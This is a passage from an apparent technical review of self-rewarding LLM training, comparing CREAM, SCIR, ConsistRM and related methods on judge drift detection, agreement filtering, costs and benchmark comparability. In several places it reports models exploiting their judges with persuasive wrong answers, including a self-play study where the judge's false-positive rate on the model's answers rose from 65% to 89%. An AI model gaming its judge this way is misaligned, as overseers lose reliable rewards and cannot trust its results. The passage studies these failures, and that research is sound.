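where λ is the size of the bet, set from earlier items only. This version bets that the judge has become more lenient, and a second one bets on the opposite. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, so a large gain is evidence of a change. With five scoring criteria, the alarm goes off when any stake reaches 100, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 10%, however often one looks. Ordinary significance tests offer no such protection when someone repeats them after every item. On the same data, they raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

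In one experiment, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted average scores by at most 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 labelled items and one re-scoring for every five new answers, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on general assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. The whole monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, and re-scoring accounted for 20 of those percentage points.

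A training loop could do this with less compute, because it needs to re-score the labelled set only once per round. A set of 200 pairs has 400 answers to score, less than 1% of the roughly 48,000 that the current model scores in a round of CREAM. The main expense would be the human labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new judge corrects 15 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones in every 100 pairs. On 200 pairs, it would correct 30 mistakes and make 20 new ones. That is a difference of 10, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7. On 800 pairs, the difference would be 40, compared with about 14 from chance, which is much stronger evidence that the new judge is better.

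Counting correct verdicts would also suit a training loop better than Li's average gap, because the average may not change if a judge becomes too generous to some answers and too harsh to others. The test also pools all topics, so it can miss a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions. If people's standards change, the old labels no longer reflect them.

The most serious limitation of a fixed set is that it can be used to detect changes in the judge, but not new answers that exploit an unchanged judge. In the self-play study, the original judge would have scored the same on a fixed set before and after training, while its false-positive rate on the model's own answers rose from 65% to 89%. Detecting that rise requires labelling a fresh sample of the model's answers each round, which costs much more than re-scoring old ones.

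Label errors also matter, especially if the loop trains on the labels instead of only using them to raise an alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system for improving prompts that deleted correct legal-compliance rules because they conflicted with one corrupted label.

### Keeping the judge current on checkable tasks

Developers can instead keep retraining the judge on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model still compares its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria, and those comparisons serve as rewards. It also works on math problems with known results and programming tasks with tests. Training the judge on the outcomes of these checks keeps it current with the model's latest answers. If the model starts writing persuasive but wrong solutions, some of them will appear in the training data correctly labeled as wrong,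 whereas a fixed set of examples can't include these new solutions.

The method adds little work where a model already trains on such tasks, since the answers and the checks already exist. It is less certain to help with essays and advice, because it relies on better judgment of mathematics and code carrying over to them, and no program can confirm that it has. Being able to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee sound judgment of someone else's solution. The 4B judge in the self-play study could solve 93% of the problems, yet with the verification prompt it accepted 72% of the wrong answers.

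Where a reliable check exists, it may be better to use it directly as the reward. *RLVP* (2026) compares simple rules with a model's criticism of its own actions. In a setting where every attempt at the task failed, a fixed rule worked as a training reward in every run. The model learned nothing from its own criticism, even though that criticism caught every violation the rule did. Freezing the critic made no difference, and the paper attributes the failure to the critic's false-positive rate of about 6%, not to changes in the critic during training.

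*AudioRSI* (2026) combines the two for questions about audio recordings. A copy of the model, refreshed only periodically, compares the current model's lines of reasoning in pairs, and the reward is

reward = outcome reward + α × share of comparisons won

If the outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any α below 1 guarantees that a correct answer earns more than the most persuasive wrong one. The critic only affects the ranking of answers with the same outcome. When a request has no checkable outcome, the outcome term disappears and the reward again depends entirely on the judge.

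## What stability costs across the methods

The methods in the earlier sections all let something besides the judge's latest verdict influence training, such as an old checkpoint, a second judge or a stored label. As a result, the model may learn more slowly from correct new judgments, it may train on fewer or weaker examples, and each round may take more computation.

| Method | What it compares or anchors | What happens to doubtful labels | Extra computation and storage | Longest test | Largest model | Judge's accuracy measured? |
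|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Rankings by the current model and the previous checkpoint | All labels in the round become softer | One more checkpoint, which scores every answer | 5 rounds | 13B, for 2 rounds | Yes, on RewardBench and self-generated answers |
| SCIR | The model's prompted judge and its implicit reward | DPO skips the pair | Four judge prompts per pair at each step | 3 rounds | 7B | On RewardBench only |
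| ConsistRM | Current votes and stored labels | The judge skips the pair if they cancel out | Stored labels and an embedding model | 4 epochs | 14B | Yes, on benchmarks and training labels |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Rejected answers, often from the SFT model | Nothing special | A temporary model and three times as many answers per prompt | 2 rounds | 70B | No |
| SeRA | Implicit rewards from the last two rounds | Pairs with small margins drop out | Up to two earlier checkpoints | 5 rounds, on a 1.1B model | 7B | Only similarity to Claude 3's choices |
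| Co-rewarding-II | Labels from a slowly updated copy | Nothing special | Eight more solutions per problem | About 300 steps on the larger dataset | 8B | Yes, against correct answers |

The longest tests used small models, and the 70B test lasted only two rounds. In CREAM's experiments, most of the plain loop's decline came in rounds 4 and 5, so a test of two or three rounds could easily end before the failure these methods are meant to prevent appears.

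### When filtering by agreement helps

Suppose the current judge is right on 70% of pairs and an older judge on 65%, and the model trains only on pairs where they agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%. They agree on 56% of pairs, and the label is right on 45.5/56 = 81% of those, 11 points more than with the current judge alone.

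Now suppose the older judge is right only where the current one is also right. Both are right on 65% of pairs and both are wrong on 30%, so they agree on 95%, and accuracy on those pairs is 65/95 = 68%. The filter has made the labels slightly worse, because every label it discarded corrected a mistake by the older judge.

A short formula covers both cases. Let a and b be the two judges' accuracies and A the share of pairs on which they agree. However their errors overlap, the share of pairs that both get right exceeds the share that both get wrong by a + b − 1. It follows that

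accuracy where they agree = 1/2 + (a + b − 1) / (2A)

When two judges are both better than chance and their accuracies are held fixed, the labels they agree on become less reliable as they agree more often. The table shows the formula's results for the same two judges.

| Pairs both get wrong | Pairs they agree on | Label accuracy where they agree | Current judge's accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
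| 0% | 35% | 100% | 54% |
| 10.5% (independent errors) | 56% | 81% | 56% |
| 20% | 75% | 73% | 60% |
| 26.25% | 87.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% (every error shared) | 95% | 68% | 100% |

The filter raises accuracy as long as the older judge shares less than seven eighths of the current judge's errors, even though the current judge is right on most of the pairs where the two disagree. In the earlier example, the older judge was right on 70 of 100 pairs and the current judge on 75. The current judge was right on 15 of the 25 pairs where they disagreed, but discarding all 25 would still raise label accuracy from 75% to 80%.

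CREAM keeps every pair, so its labels would be 70% accurate in every row. If C equalled the agreement rate, CREAM would train towards a probability of 56% when the two judges' errors were independent, and 95% when the older judge made all the same errors as the newer one. It would therefore soften labels least when agreement was the weakest evidence of accuracy.

Successive checkpoints probably share most of their errors, since each starts from the previous one's weights. In the CREAM paper, Wang and colleagues found judging accuracies between about 51% and 61% on self-generated pairs, and a consistency rate of 92% in round 2. If two judges were each right on 60% of pairs and agreed on 92%, their agreed labels would be 61% accurate. This estimate is rough because the two measurements come from different sets of pairs, but it suggests that dropping the pairs that judges disagreed on would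 have improved the labels very little.

SCIR compares two different ways of judging, which may share fewer errors. But if one judge guesses at random, the agreed labels are exactly as accurate as the other judge's labels, so the filter discards half the data without improving accuracy. SCIR also trains its judges to agree, which raises A. According to the formula, this makes the agreed labels less accurate unless the judges also improve.

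### Slower learning from correct judgments

Measuring this downside directly would require checking how often the current judge was right when it contradicted the older or second one. The papers on CREAM, SCIR and ConsistRM don't report that figure. Zhou and colleagues came closest by testing SCIR's judges separately and together on RewardBench, but they didn't report the accuracy of the disputed verdicts or the group sizes needed to calculate it.

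Two experiments removed the influence of new judgments entirely. Co-rewarding with a frozen copy and ConsistRM with its first labels fixed both scored between 1 and 3 points lower than the full methods. New judgments therefore seem to improve scores, but these experiments don't measure how much a method loses by only slowing their effect.

Llama-3 improved more under CREAM than under the plain loop in each of the first two rounds, so CREAM shows no obvious slowdown. However, the plain loop also trained the model on its wrong labels at full strength, which could have reduced its gain. CREAM could therefore have made the model learn less from correct labels and still come out ahead.

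Temporal Self-Rewarding uses the current judge for all scoring, so it doesn't constrain new judgments. How much its stability limits improvement depends on which answers stay fixed. Wang and colleagues also ran SPIN, an earlier method that uses a dataset's answers as the chosen ones and the current model's answers as the rejected ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.96% after SFT to 6.83% after four rounds of SPIN. A version of SPIN that rejected only the model's lowest-scoring answers reached 7.20%. The plain loop reached 19.69%, and the version of Temporal Self-Rewarding that only adds old rejected answers reached 29.06%.

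Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's weak result to its fixed chosen answers, which limit how far the model can improve. A fixed rejected answer doesn't impose this limit, since the model only has to move away from it. The dataset's answers may also have been a poor target for this model, which had already trained on 5,000 answers from the same collection.

### Fewer or weaker examples

A model does not necessarily learn more from more accurate labels. Suppose one wrong label cancels the effect of one right label. Without a filter, 100 pairs from the 70% judge contain 70 right labels and 30 wrong ones, a surplus of 40. Filtering those pairs with the 65% judge leaves a surplus of 35 in every row of the table. The filter can make training less noisy by removing labels that cancel each other, but it also slightly reduces the surplus of right labels. Getting the same number of pairs after filtering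 also takes more prompts, about 1.8 times as many if the judges' errors are independent.

CREAM doesn't discard pairs, but Wang and colleagues report how consistently its checkpoints ranked the answers to each prompt, so we can estimate what a filter would have discarded. Dropping every prompt with a consistency below 0.6 would have removed 78% of prompts in round 1, but only 0.6%, 2%, 1% and 7% in rounds 2 to 5. The round 1 figure may be so high only because of the mismatch in that round's scoring.

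A stricter filter could require both checkpoints to choose the same best and worst answers out of five. Under CREAM, the model after round 1 made the same choices as the SFT model for 19% of prompts, and the model after round 2 matched its predecessor for 59%. In the plain loop, the figures were 3% and 12%, compared with the 5% expected from two unrelated rankings. This filter would therefore have left the plain loop with very little data.

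Weaker labels do not seem to have lowered CREAM's accuracy on its benchmarks. Giving hard labels to more of the prompts on which the checkpoints agreed either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how many pairs passed SCIR's filter. If SCIR's judges had disagreed as often as those in the plain loop, DPO would have started with about 2,000 of the 4,000 pairs, and more would have passed as the judges came to agree. None of the ablations also applied DPO to the disputed pairs, so the effect of discarding them is unknown.

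SCIR also loses some contrast, because it picks two of the four answers at random, while the plain loop picks the highest- and lowest-scoring. If answer quality follows a bell curve and the judge ranks perfectly, the average quality gap in SCIR's pairs is 55% of that in the plain loop's. A noisy judge would reduce the plain loop's advantage. But the plain loop loses pairs because it cannot use tied scores. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it trained on 3,075, 2,957 and 3,168 pairs in its three rounds, about a quarter fewer than SCIR started with.

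Liang and colleagues tested the value of discarding bad labels most directly, by using human labels to remove every wrong label from ConsistRM's training. No agreement filter could be that precise, but the average score barely changed, with small gains on RewardBench and JudgeBench and a net loss across the other three benchmarks. Even a perfect filter may help little when only about a tenth of the labels are wrong. There is no equivalent test for the loops with much less accurate judges.

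### Extra computation

The papers on CREAM, SCIR, ConsistRM and Temporal Self-Rewarding don't report running times, so one has to estimate the costs from their procedures.

CREAM probably needs the least extra computation of the methods that train a model to write answers. The plain loop with implicit rewards already scores each answer with the current model and with M0. From round 2 on, CREAM also scores each answer with the previous checkpoint, which adds about 48,000 answers to score per round but none to generate. At two bytes per weight, an extra checkpoint of an 8B model takes about 16 gigabytes. The reversed pairs add almost no computation if the program calculates both directions of the loss from the same log-probabilities. Training separately on a reversed copy of the data would double the work.

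CREAM calculates C automatically, which avoids a search over possible values. Wang and colleagues list full fine-tuning over several rounds as a limitation because it takes a lot of time and compute, but the plain loop takes just as much. They suggest that training only a small part of the model could reduce both.

SCIR adds much more computation to each training step. Ordinary DPO runs forward and backward passes of the current model over both answers, plus a forward pass of the reference model. SCIR also processes four judge prompts, each containing both answers, and often has to run backward passes through them. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass and each judge prompt is about as long as the two answers together, a SCIR step takes two to four times as much compute as a DPO step. SCIR saves some compute elsewhere because its judge only assigns a probability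 to a verdict, while the plain loop's judge generates a justification of up to 100 words for every answer it scores.

ConsistRM adds little computation to ordinary GRPO training, which already samples several assessments of each pair. The stored labels take almost no space. The embedding model has 4 billion parameters, as many as the smallest judge, and processes about 106,000 critiques in each epoch of that judge's training. Liang and colleagues used one server with eight A800 GPUs for most models and two servers for the 14B model.

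After training, the 4B ConsistRM judge was also tested with voting over up to 16 sampled verdicts per pair. It kept improving with more votes and eventually matched an 8B model. If matching it requires all 16 votes, voting takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the 8B model once, so it is a poor substitute for a larger judge unless memory is the main constraint.

A fair test would give the plain loop the same amount of extra computation. Temporal Self-Rewarding did this only for DPO training. SCIR did not do it, so part of its lead could come from the extra computation in each step.

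### Why the published scores do not line up

The original papers do not test these methods against one another. Zhou and colleagues discuss CREAM but do not run it, the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper cites both CREAM and SCIR but runs neither, and ConsistRM's baselines include neither.

The papers also measure success differently, so a 10-point gain means something different in each. CREAM's main scores are accuracies on questions from the same benchmarks as its training prompts. SCIR and Temporal Self-Rewarding mainly report win rates against a GPT-4 model, while SeRA reports win rates against each model's own SFT version, with Claude 3 as the evaluator. Co-rewarding measures how well models do mathematics, and ConsistRM measures how well they judge.

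Comparing methods can be misleading even when they share a benchmark. CREAM raised Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K by about 3 points in two rounds, while SCIR left Mistral-7B's almost unchanged after three. But CREAM's prompts included questions from the GSM8K training set, while SCIR's were general instructions.

The plain loop also varies from paper to paper, so each method's lead over it is hard to compare. Two of the papers ran the plain loop on Mistral-7B with a prompted judge and the same five-point scale. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with SCIR's for comparison.

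| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, run by Zhou and colleagues | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Plain loop, run for the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

After three rounds, the two plain loops were 15 points apart, a larger gap than the one between SCIR and its own baseline. The unregularized loop in one paper finished slightly ahead of SCIR in the other. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the baselines because no code or data was public. The two loops used different fine-tuning data and prompts, sampled different numbers of answers per prompt (four and seven), and were evaluated by different GPT-4 models. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. A weak baseline makes the method compared with it look better, so we can't tell from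 SCIR's and Temporal Self-Rewarding's leads over their own plain loops which method would win under the same conditions.

### Tests by other groups

Independent tests could settle some of this, but few seem to exist. One is *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which compares CREAM with the plain loop on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The training questions come from MMLU-Pro, ARC and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. GPT-5 assesses both the models' answers and the rewards they assign.

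These settings extend CREAM to the Qwen family and to safety questions, but the study is mainly about how attacks can disrupt self-rewarding training. Resisting an attack is a different problem from avoiding gradual drift in training that no one attacks. The study may also use a different version of CREAM. It sets a sampling temperature for the model's rewards, which suggests a prompted judge, whereas CREAM normally uses the implicit reward. In the original experiments, CREAM with a prompted judge barely improved on the SFT model.

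SCIR seems to have had even less outside testing. Later work on self-improvement often uses the plain loop and meta-rewarding as baselines, as *SERL* (2025) and *SEIF* (2026) do. *SERL* compares methods on summarization and open-ended writing using Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o judging each pair of outputs in both orders. *SEIF* rebuilds its baselines from 5,120 instructions to which the model has added constraints.

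These comparisons introduce more versions of the plain loop. *SERL* treats the original recipe's judging examples as an external training signal. Leaving them out would make a comparison of purely self-taught methods fairer, but it would also weaken the baseline's judge considerably, because most of the judge's improvement in the original experiment came from those examples.
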